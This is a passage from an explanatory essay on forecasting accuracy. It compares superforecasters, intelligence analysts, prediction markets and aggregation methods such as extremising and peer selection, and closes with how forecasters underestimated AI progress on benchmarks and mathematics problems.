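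The elite market also helps separate the effect of selecting forecasters from the effect of grouping them. Its traders worked individually, with no team to share articles or arguments, and still beat the ordinary market by 20%. The elite poll beat the ordinary poll by 23%. Superforecasters evidently kept most of their advantage without teaming up with each other, though traders can learn something from each other's prices.

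One weakness of the comparison between the two elite groups is that the project did not randomly assign their members, as it did most ordinary forecasters. Superforecasters from earlier seasons chose their own system, and 85 of 107 stayed in the team polls. New superforecasters mostly went to the system most like their previous one. If the keenest or most able people preferred teams, the polls would have gained an advantage unrelated to the polling method. Atanasov and colleagues think any such advantage was small. Since it would have favoured the polls, it gives no reason to think that markets are worse.

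If selection is the main factor, it matters how well each system finds good forecasters. Polls ranked ordinary forecasters more consistently. The correlation between one season's rank and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can determine a trader's rank for the season. However, superforecasters who had qualified through a market did as well in the elite teams as those who had qualified through a poll, although only 21 had come from markets. Given more than a hundred scored questions, either system can find a few exceptional people among thousands, but polls are better for ranking everyone else.

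### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The most famous claim from this research is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could see classified information. An early version appeared in David Ignatius's *Washington Post* column on November 1, 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data.

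The evidence people usually cite for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, IARPA's manager for the programme, and colleagues compared Good Judgment's forecasts with prices on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded. On 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, Good Judgment's forecasts were 34.7% more accurate. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius can't have been describing the finished study. They don't know what the column's figure was based on.

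The winning forecasts in Goldstein and colleagues' study came from an algorithm called "all surveys logit", which pooled forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary members of the project's polls. Oliver, discussing the claim on the Effective Altruism Forum, stressed that thousands of people had taken part in those polls and only a fraction were superforecasters. Even Atanasov and colleagues make the mistake of citing the study as showing that elite forecasters in team polls beat professional analysts.

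The two sides also used different systems. Analysts traded in a market, while Good Judgment's volunteers stated probabilities that an algorithm then weighted and adjusted. A market open only to people in the intelligence services is likely to be thin, and thin markets can perform badly whoever is trading. Some unknown part of the 34.7% difference is therefore due to how the forecasts were collected and combined.

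Good Judgment had no superforecaster market that year, so nobody could compare one with the analysts' market. It ran one the following year, and its chief data scientist found no significant difference between that market and "all surveys logit" on the same questions. This makes it plausible that a superforecaster market would also have beaten the analysts' market, but this inference combines results from two different years. No data exist on whether individual superforecasters were more accurate than individual analysts.

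It is also unclear how well the market represented the analysts' normal work, which is mainly writing reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in the reports. Reports tend to use phrases such as "it is likely that" rather than numbers, so five analysts who had not written them read them and inferred the probabilities. The market was significantly more accurate. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel (2019) disputed whether this was enough to show that the market was better.

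Kokotajlo quotes a more careful version of the claim, that the Good Judgment Project as a whole beat the intelligence community's market by 25% or 30%. This is still striking, because most of the project's members were amateurs working from public information. But the result reflects the project's whole system for recruiting, training and selecting forecasters and pooling their forecasts, so it can't be credited to superforecasters alone.

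### How accurate are real-money markets?

The ACE markets had a few hundred traders and used play money. Today's largest prediction markets have far more traders and stronger incentives. Kalshi is a regulated exchange in the United States, and Polymarket runs on a blockchain. In 2024 traders exchanged about $3.6 billion on Polymarket's main presidential election contract and more than $250 million on Kalshi's. At that scale, illiquidity should not be a problem.

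*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares market prices with statistical models over the last month of the campaign, using data that Kalshi supplied. In the national race, Kalshi, Polymarket and two other sources of betting odds had average daily Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 on the 0-to-1 scale. Three leading poll-based models scored 0.241 to 0.252. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, fell in between at 0.219.

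The national race is a single event, so that result isn't decisive. A score of 0.166 is equivalent to steadily giving Donald Trump, who won, a 59% chance, and 0.25 is equivalent to giving him 50%. If Kamala Harris had won, a steady 59% for Trump would have scored about 0.35, and a steady 50% would still have scored 0.25. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so these were hardly separate tests. The nineteen Senate races, where Kalshi beat both models that forecast them, are a more varied test.

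As in the ACE experiment, order-book prices were less accurate when there was little trading. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. Kalshi scored 0.241 on those races, worse than the 0.192 scored by the model from the website FiveThirtyEight.

Crane and Strumpf also found that Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, which critics had taken as a reason to distrust the prices. But traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of the places where they lived. A market price gives most weight to whoever trades most, so it can be accurate even if the average participant is not. This is also a kind of selection, since forecasters partly select themselves by how much they are willing to bet.

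A broader study suggests large markets still have systematic errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to see whether events happened as often as prices implied. Political prices on both exchanges were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a probability of roughly 83%. Sports prices were nearly calibrated in the last two days before resolution, while weather prices tended to be too extreme. Many political contracts depend on the same election, so the evidence on politics is weaker than the number of trades suggests. Le also estimates that around half of the variation in calibration between types of contract is noise.

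Accuracy also depends on the subject. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets predicted the course of infectious diseases less accurately than simple statistical methods did. Traders choose what to bet on, and few of them are epidemiologists. Markets have missed badly even in politics. Traders on both exchanges strongly favoured Francesca Hong in Wisconsin's Democratic primary in August 2026, but she lost, and Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, describes the damage to the markets' reputation. One upset is weak evidence of poor calibration, though, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 95% favourites lose one time in twenty.

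In the midterm elections of November 2026, markets no longer had a clear lead over models. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets were no better than forecasts based on polls and similar data for most of the campaign, but pulled ahead as Election Day approached. On control of the Senate, which the Democrats won, the final scores on the scale to 1, where lower is better, were 0.032 for the Silver Bulletin model, 0.043 for FiftyPlusOne, 0.056 for Polymarket and 0.060 for Kalshi. Three other models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. The two best models gave the winning side a higher probability than the markets did, whereas in 2024 the markets had given it a higher probability than the models. The 2026 scores come from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* by Morris (2026),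 who runs FiftyPlusOne, and they too depend on one event.

A market can improve a model's forecasts without being more accurate than the model. Rossbach (2026), in *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, averaged market prices with forecasts from a model based on polls and other data for Senate and governors' races in 2022 and 2024. Ninety days before the election, the average had a Brier score 28% lower than the model alone in both years. At thirty days, the improvement was 5% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. By the last day, adding the prices made the forecast worse in 2022 and hardly changed it in 2024. The early gains were largest in close races and in races with few polls, where traders had the most opportunity to add information missing from the model.

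There is less evidence on how real-money markets compare with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* found that superforecasters beat Polymarket on central bank decisions, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. *The copier line* tested the comparison less directly, using the market questions on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people with language models. The superforecasters' median did slightly better than the market price (p = 0.017), but the analysis tested 527 entries, and none was significantly better than the price after correction for multiple tests.

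Good Judgment's most recent comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), used forecasts for 16 races from the day before the November election. Superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 on the 0-to-1 scale. Good Judgment calculated these scores on the assumption that Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where counting continued for two weeks. She did win, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026).

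Sixteen races are too few to show whether superforecasters or Polymarket forecast better, and one race had a large effect on the result. Iowa was the only state where they favoured different candidates. Superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance, while Polymarket's price implied 43%. Turek won, and that race accounts for about 40% of the difference between the average scores. If he had lost, the gap would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the winning Democrats in Ohio, Michigan, Kansas and South Carolina. Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year, so a slightly more favourable view of their chances would have helped in all of these races.

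## What do aggregation algorithms and larger crowds add?

The Good Judgment Project needed years of scored questions to find superforecasters. Changing the formula that combines people's answers takes much less effort, and recruiting more people of the same kind is at least simple. The project's records show roughly how much accuracy each change adds.

### The Good Judgment Project's algorithm

Atanasov and colleagues describe an algorithm that dropped old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, averaged the remaining forecasts and pushed the average away from 50%.

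The first step drops older forecasts, because some people make a forecast and never update it. In the fourth season, the algorithm kept only about the latest 20% of ordinary teams' forecasts on each question but 73% of superforecasters' forecasts, probably because superforecasters updated more often and so had fewer stale forecasts.

The weights in the second step depended mainly on past Brier scores. Forecasters also got more weight if they updated their forecasts often, spent more time on the site, or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. The most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one in ordinary teams and 13 times in superforecaster teams.

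In the third step, the project could average the forecasts as probabilities or as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Averaging log-odds gives confident people more influence. Forecasts of 50% and 99% average to about 75% as probabilities, but to 91% as log-odds. A forecast of 100% has infinite log-odds and would outweigh all the others, so the organiser must first replace it with something like 99%.

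The last step is extremising:

extremised forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Here p is the average and a controls the size of the push. If a is 1, the forecast stays the same. The project set a to 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. It chose all these settings using earlier seasons, so the fourth season's questions were a fair test.

In an invented example, five people give an event probabilities of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, for a simple average of 52%. The two lowest forecasts are old, and dropping them raises the average to 63%. The person who said 80% has the best record, and giving that forecast three times the weight of each of the other two raises the average to 70%. Extremizing with a = 1.5 then gives 0.7^1.5/(0.7^1.5 + 0.3^1.5) = 0.586/(0.586 + 0.164), or 78%. On the 0-to-2 scale, these adjustments improve the Brier score from 0.46 to 0.10 if the event happens,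 but worsen it from 0.54 to 1.22 if it doesn't.

### Why averaging makes a crowd underconfident

McAndrew and colleagues cite a proof that averaging different calibrated forecasts necessarily produces a miscalibrated one, so even an average of well-calibrated forecasts can need adjustment. Ann and Ben, who each had one clue, show why. Suppose each clue points the right way 70% of the time. When Ann says 70%, Ben also says 70% in 58% of cases, and the event then happens 84% of the time. In the other 42% of cases Ben says 30%, and the event happens half the time. Overall, the event happens in 70% of the cases where Ann says 70%, so she is calibrated. But when their average is 70%, the event happens 84% of the time.

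Random errors have a similar effect near the ends of the scale. If the right forecast is 97%, a careless person can be at most three points too high but easily twenty points too low, so the average of many careless forecasts will be too low.

Extremising with an exponent of 2 turns Ann and Ben's 70% into the right answer, because it squares the odds of 7 to 3. Three people with separate clues would need an exponent of 3, and the ten people who each saw a different coin flip would need 10. If everyone had found the same clue, the right exponent would be 1. The exponent is therefore a guess about how much of the forecasters' evidence is separate. A lower exponent for superforecasters makes sense if each of them already knew more of the relevant facts. Another approach is to ask people about the overlap. *Wanted*, a blog post by Robin Hanson on early lessons from the ACE tournament, reports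 that asking people how much their opinion would change if they knew what others knew worked better than asking how confident they were.

The formula also assumes a starting point of 50%. Suppose only 20% of events of some kind happen, and Ann and Ben each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. The right combined forecast is about 42%, but extremising with an exponent of 1.5 lowers the 30% to 22%.

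Extremising reduces accuracy even more when most people are wrong. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested it on 14 sets of human judgments. In one set of 50 factual questions, the majority was right on only 58%. The simple average scored 0.452 on the 0-to-2 scale, while an extremised average of log-odds scored 0.681, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time.

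### What the algorithm gained

On the tournament's own questions, the algorithm helped. The table shows Brier scores from the fourth season, on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Crowd | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team polls, full algorithm | 0.228 | 0.203 | 11% |
| Superforecaster team polls, full algorithm | 0.166 | 0.156 | 6% |
| Superforecaster market, extremising only | 0.173 | 0.161 | 7% |

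Changing the details of the method made little difference. For superforecasters, the log-odds version scored 0.157 and the version that averaged probabilities scored 0.156. For the market, the best exponent in hindsight, 1.75, would have scored 0.158.

Using better forecasters improved accuracy much more than using a better formula. The ordinary crowd's simple average scored 0.228. Applying the algorithm improved that score by 0.025, switching to superforecasters improved it by 0.062, and doing both improved it by 0.072. The combined gain was less than the sum of the two, partly because the algorithm's weights are a mild form of selection, so there is less reason to reweight forecasters once an organiser has removed the weaker ones.

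A gain of this size can still change which method is most accurate. In the two seasons covered by *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, market prices beat the simple average of the polls. Team polls beat market prices only after the project discounted old forecasts, weighted forecasters by past performance and recalibrated the result.

Weighting forecasters is difficult because their track records are noisy. McAndrew and colleagues report that sophisticated methods have generally improved only marginally on equal weights. The Good Judgment Project had an unusual advantage because it could estimate skill from around a hundred resolved questions each season.

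It may also help to weight forecasters by how much they improve the crowd's forecast. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2015) compared the crowd's performance with and without each person, then gave weight only to people who improved it. Someone who repeats what everyone else thinks contributes little under this measure, however accurate they are. On almost 200 current events with 1,233 forecasters, this method beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy.

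### Recovering what the average loses

All these weights need questions that have already resolved. Some other methods try to find the better-informed people without knowing any outcomes.

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed an algorithm that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Perhaps 60% of people say yes, but on average people expect 75% to say yes. The algorithm chooses "no", even though most people said yes, because 40% chose it and only 25% were expected to. This works because people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, while people who believe it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement.

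The method chooses an answer but doesn't give a probability. A later version, minimal pivoting, doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of other people's forecasts. If people give Philadelphia a 60% chance on average but expect others to average 75%, the result is 2 × 60% − 75%, or 45%. The subtraction is meant to remove information that everyone shares, which the average would otherwise count too heavily.

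Wang and colleagues tested minimal pivoting on seven sets of questions from Prelec's research. It clearly beat the simple average on two or three sets and did worse on three others. It scored 0.42 on average, compared with 0.41 for the simple average. The original surprisingly popular method did worse than minimal pivoting throughout. These questions were about existing facts, such as state capitals. The forecasting tournaments in the study hadn't asked people to predict each other's answers, so the study gives no evidence that either method improves real forecasts.

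Weighting by peer agreement needs no extra answers. If people's mistakes are unrelated, the truth is the main thing that can make them agree across many questions, so someone whose forecasts agree with others' more than chance would explain is probably accurate. In the simplest version, the organiser treats a pooled forecast as though it were the outcome and scores everyone against it. Wang and colleagues tried five measures of peer agreement. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the ten highest-scoring forecasters, or of the top 10% of the whole group if that was more people.

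The five measures gave similar results. The next table uses one that estimates how much each person's answers reveal about other people's. Scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, averaged across the sets in each column. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was a later IARPA tournament.

| Method | Good Judgment Project (4 sets) | Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3 sets) | Prelec's questions (7 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
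| Simple average | 0.161 | 0.180 | 0.410 |
| Extremised log-odds average | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.526 |
| Peer selection, simple average | 0.083 | 0.175 | 0.321 |
| Peer selection, extremised | 0.069 | 0.169 | 0.375 |

(The Good Judgment scores are lower than those in the previous table because Wang and colleagues used only each person's final forecast, when many questions were nearly settled.)

On the Good Judgment Project's questions, peer selection halved the error of the simple average, but extremising everyone's forecasts did just as well. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, extremising alone did best and peer selection hardly helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that each person there answered too few questions for the method to score them reliably. Peer selection's main advantage is that it is safer, since it helped on Prelec's questions, where extremising was harmful. But it depends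 on mistakes being mostly unrelated, because people who share a misconception will get high scores from each other.

### How many forecasters are enough?

The best evidence on how size affects a skilled crowd is the comparison described in the first section. Using all ten superforecaster teams instead of two, about five times as many people, improved the score by only 6%, from 0.176 to 0.166. If the gain from extra teams shrinks as the formula for correlated errors implies, a single team would have scored about 0.19, and an unlimited number of similar teams about 0.164. By that estimate, ten teams achieved about 90% of the possible improvement over one.

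Adding more ordinary forecasters wouldn't have closed the gap with the superforecasters. The simple average of more than 300 ordinary forecasters scored 0.228. Atanasov and colleagues tried ten different pairs of superforecaster teams, and the simple average of every pair beat the full algorithm applied to the whole ordinary crowd. But these superforecasters were very active, answering more than 70% of the questions on average.

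For smaller crowds, the best data come from Metaculus, where anyone can forecast. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, by Charles Dillon, examined more than 600 yes/no questions that lasted less than a year. Dillon found that, a quarter of the way through the questions' duration, doubling the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower on the 0-to-1 scale. The uncertainty range included no improvement. Popular questions may also be easier or harder than others.

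Tracking the same questions as more forecasters joined avoids that problem. Across 163 questions, the community's median forecast scored 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight, 0.193 with 16 and 0.179 with 32. Some of this improvement probably came from news that arrived in the meantime. On 30 more popular questions, the score fell from 0.198 with eight forecasters to 0.173 with 90, though not steadily. Dillon concluded that a forecast from ten people deserved nearly as much trust as one from thirty.

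Averaging would produce the early flattening even if no forecaster copied another. Copying could also produce it, since later forecasters can see the existing median, but forecasts should then bunch together as a question attracts more people. Dillon found no sign of bunching, as the middle half of forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points both with eight people and with 32.

Larger groups can do worse than smaller ones in either-or votes. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that groups of about five to seven randomly selected people were likely to outperform larger ones on such choices. A mixture of easy and hard questions can cause this. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, and that their errors are independent. One person is right 62.5% of the time overall, and a majority of seven is right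 68% of the time. A majority of 101 is right only 58% of the time, because it is almost certain to be right on the easy questions but usually wrong on the hard ones. A simple average of probabilities doesn't have this problem, because its expected squared error can't rise as an organiser draws more people at random from the same pool.

### When a small selected crowd is better

If ten people capture most of the benefit of pooling, an organiser might do better still by choosing the right ten. Mannes and colleagues tested this on laboratory estimates and economists' forecasts. They divided each method's average error by that of a typical panel member, so lower numbers are better and 1 means no improvement.

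In the laboratory data, averaging everyone gave an error of 0.63, while following the person with the best cumulative record gave 0.75. Averaging the best two people gave 0.64, and averaging the best seven gave 0.56, 11% lower than the whole group's error. Among economists, averaging everyone gave an error of 0.79, and averaging the three who had done best in the previous period gave 0.75, which is 5% lower. But when the researchers ranked laboratory participants by their performance on only the previous question, no small group beat the full average.

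People don't use this method very well on their own. In another of the paper's experiments, 80 students chose which of 11 economists to follow over 24 periods, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who had to choose between one economist and the full average picked a single economist 80% of the time. Students who could choose any number most often picked two. Always using the top two would have given an average error of 0.51 percentage points on interest rates, compared with 0.48 for averaging all 11 and 0.47 for using the top three. Only 16 of the 80 students beat the full average.

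Mannes, Soll and Larrick published a larger version of the work in 2014 as *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Soll and Larrick's business school, Duke Fuqua, says the method is meant for choosing from perhaps 30 to 100 people. It can also work with a far larger pool. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) used data from fantasy soccer, which has millions of players, and found that small groups identified in advance could beat the larger crowd. Hanson's post similarly reports that most of the value in his team's ACE forecasts came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants.

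Metaculus provides the main evidence on the other side. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, took the 5 to 30 forecasters with the highest reputation scores on each question and compared their median with the whole crowd's. The selected group was never clearly more accurate, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters it was less accurate on average. Even removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate. Metaculus's own algorithm, which keeps everyone but gives more weight to people with good records and extremises the result, usually did best.

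This conflicts with the superforecaster results less than it seems to. Metaculus reputation is a rough guide to skill, because it partly reflects how much people participate and new users start with a low score. The analysis also scored forecasts over a question's whole life, which favors large crowds. Ten good forecasters who each visit once will fall behind the news, while a crowd of 200 will usually include someone who has just updated. A small crowd therefore needs members who keep working on the question, and Metaculus users with high reputations had no arrangement like the superforecasters' teams, invitations and frequent updates.

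### The shape of the curve

Together, these results give a rough curve of error against crowd size. If the squared error of a combined forecast from two typical Metaculus forecasters is set at 100, eight forecasters reduce it to about 83, and 32 reduce it to about 76. If the crowd then improved at the same rate as the superforecaster teams, another fivefold increase, to 160 people, would reduce it to about 71. The improvement slows at around ten people and nearly stops after about thirty. Choosing better forecasters lowers the error at every crowd size, which is why two dozen superforecasters could beat hundreds of ordinary forecasters.

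The curve for superforecasters was measured only for two to ten teams, whose members shared information within each team. Nobody has drawn a comparable curve for markets from the ACE data. Traders react to each other's prices, so researchers can't remove half the traders afterwards and recalculate the price. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to long-term trends or rare events. Dillon left out Metaculus questions that ran for more than a year because an earlier analysis had found the community's forecasts on them poorly calibrated.

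## Which errors does pooling leave in place?

Adding people to a crowd stops helping after a few dozen because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that traces forecasters' inaccuracy to bias, noise and missing information. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to what happens. Missing information is relevant evidence that a forecaster lacks or doesn't use.

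A game from the paper shows the difference. The Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, are added here. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no evidence, the right answer is 25%, which scores 0.188 on average. A forecaster who learns the first result says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and scores 0.125. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so the variation counts as information. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time always says 36%, and scores 0.200. A noisy forecaster hears about an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one and also says 0% or 50%, but scores 0.250, which is worse than the score for answering 25% with no evidence.

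Suppose a thousand people of each kind pool their forecasts. If the noisy forecasters each hear about a different toss, their noise cancels out and they average close to 25%. The biased forecasters still average 36%. Pooling doesn't help the people who know the first result, since they all have the same evidence, and it wouldn't help the noisy forecasters if they had all heard about the same unrelated toss.

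### Measuring the three parts

The model gives each event a hidden total, T, which is the sum of all past and future signals that bear on it. The event happens if T is above zero. Forecasters don't see T. They work from R, their own reading of the signals they have noticed, some of which may be irrelevant. Both quantities follow bell curves, and T has a variance of 1. The three terms are then:

bias = mean of R − mean of T

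information = covariance of R and T

noise = variance of R − covariance of R and T

The covariance measures how much R and T rise and fall together. Information runs from 0, for someone with no relevant evidence, to 1, for someone who knows the outcome in advance. The model assumes that people are unaware of their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them. They therefore treat their reading as free of both and state a probability of Φ(R/√(1 − information)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reading of zero gives a forecast of 50%.

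It is almost impossible to separate bias from noise in a single forecast, but it can be done with forecasts on many questions. If the forecasts are higher on average than the frequency of the events, the forecasters have an upward bias. The more closely forecasts follow outcomes, the more information they contain, and the remaining variation is noise. Satopää and colleagues estimated bias, information and noise together using Bayesian methods, starting from the assumption that every combination of values was equally likely. When tested on simulated forecasts with known values, their method recovered those values reasonably well.

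They then applied it to yes/no questions from the Good Judgment Project, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about a fifth of the time. Untrained people working alone had a bias of 0.36, information of 0.32 and noise of 1.02. Superforecasters had a bias of −0.09, information of 0.60 and noise of 0.28. These values imply that the untrained forecasters gave change an average probability of about 37%, compared with 21% for superforecasters.

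The effect of reducing noise depends on how much information a forecaster has, and the other effects are similarly interdependent. To divide the improvement fairly among the three values, the researchers changed them one at a time in each of the six possible orders and averaged the results. The table shows how much changing each value lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

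| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

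Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although it was designed to reduce biases such as neglecting base rates. Teamwork reduced both noise and bias and also improved forecasters' information. About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise, about a third from lower bias and the rest from better information. Contrary to the usual picture, they seem to owe more of their advantage to consistency than to spotting clues that others miss. The figure for bias is the least certain, since the model gave only a 73% probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams.

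Averaging might not have been able to supply everything in the last column. The model counts overconfidence as noise, because random errors also push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors outside their model could also end up in the noise term. Pooling will not remove such an error if many people share it.

### What each pooling method corrects

The same four researchers, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied the model to pooled forecasts in a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They treated each pooling method as if it were one more forecaster, then compared its bias, information and noise with those of the individuals whose forecasts it combined. This table summarises the results for untrained people working alone.

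| Method | Noise | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Large reduction | Some increase | Some loss |
| Probit average | Large reduction | Little change | Little change |
| Dropping old forecasts or weighting by record | Large reduction | Small reduction | Small gain |
| Recalibrating the probit average | Large reduction | Larger reduction | Larger gain |
| Regularized Bayesian aggregator | Large reduction | Reduction | Gain |
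| Prediction market | Reduction | Large reduction | Largest gain |

Thirty days before resolution, the simple average improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. These losses occur because the average pulls forecasts towards 50% and fails to combine separate evidence. A probit average avoids most of these losses. It works much like an average of log-odds, but converts each probability to a position on a bell curve instead.

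Recalibration shifts and stretches the probit average to fit the outcomes of other questions. On its own, it did about as well as combinations that also dropped old forecasts and weighted people by their records. In a breakdown of the full combination, recalibration accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias. But it could add noise to forecasts made long before resolution, probably because it fit chance patterns in past questions.

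The regularized Bayesian aggregator needs no past outcomes. It uses the size of the disagreement among forecasts to estimate how much of that disagreement must be noise, treats some of the rest as separate evidence, and usually moves the average away from 50%. Its formula has no term for bias, but it still reduced bias because people gave too high a probability to changes that seldom happened. Moving the average away from 50% therefore usually moved it in the right direction.

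Prediction markets gained the most information and were the most accurate of the methods that need no past outcomes. This result comes from two order-book markets in a single season. The researchers suggest that traders may be better than formulas at finding information, while formulas are slightly better at removing bias and noise.

Averaging superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as methods that used past outcomes, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters' remaining disagreements were mostly noise, and that there may have been little public information left for them to use. That would put them near the limit of predictability, unless they had all overlooked the same facts.

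Once averaging has removed the noise, a crowd can improve only by correcting a shared bias or by learning something new. Correcting a bias requires knowing its direction, which recalibration estimates from a record of resolved questions of the same kind. A crowd facing a new kind of question has no such record. If the event is far off, its members may also have little separate information. Satopää and colleagues found that, at longer horizons, correcting bias mattered more than combining information, and they suggest that people are then about equally ignorant.

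### Forecasts of AI progress

The clearest example of a shared error comes from forecasts of AI progress. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much.

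The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI milestones: language models' results on tests of mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group put on what happened.

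| Milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Result reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we score these as four yes/no events on the 0-to-1 scale, the superforecasters get 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Forecasting 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Extremising would have made the scores worse, because the exponent of 1.5 that the Good Judgment Project used for ordinary teams turns a forecast of 9.7% into 3.4%.

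The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, though the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Adjusting all the superforecasters' technology forecasts towards faster progress would therefore have reduced their error on AI but increased it on climate technology.

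In the tournament, pooling forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the medians beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

Forecasters underestimated AI again in 2026. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and people had solved only one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters that summer gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one during the year. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain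 unclaimed*, 2026).

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

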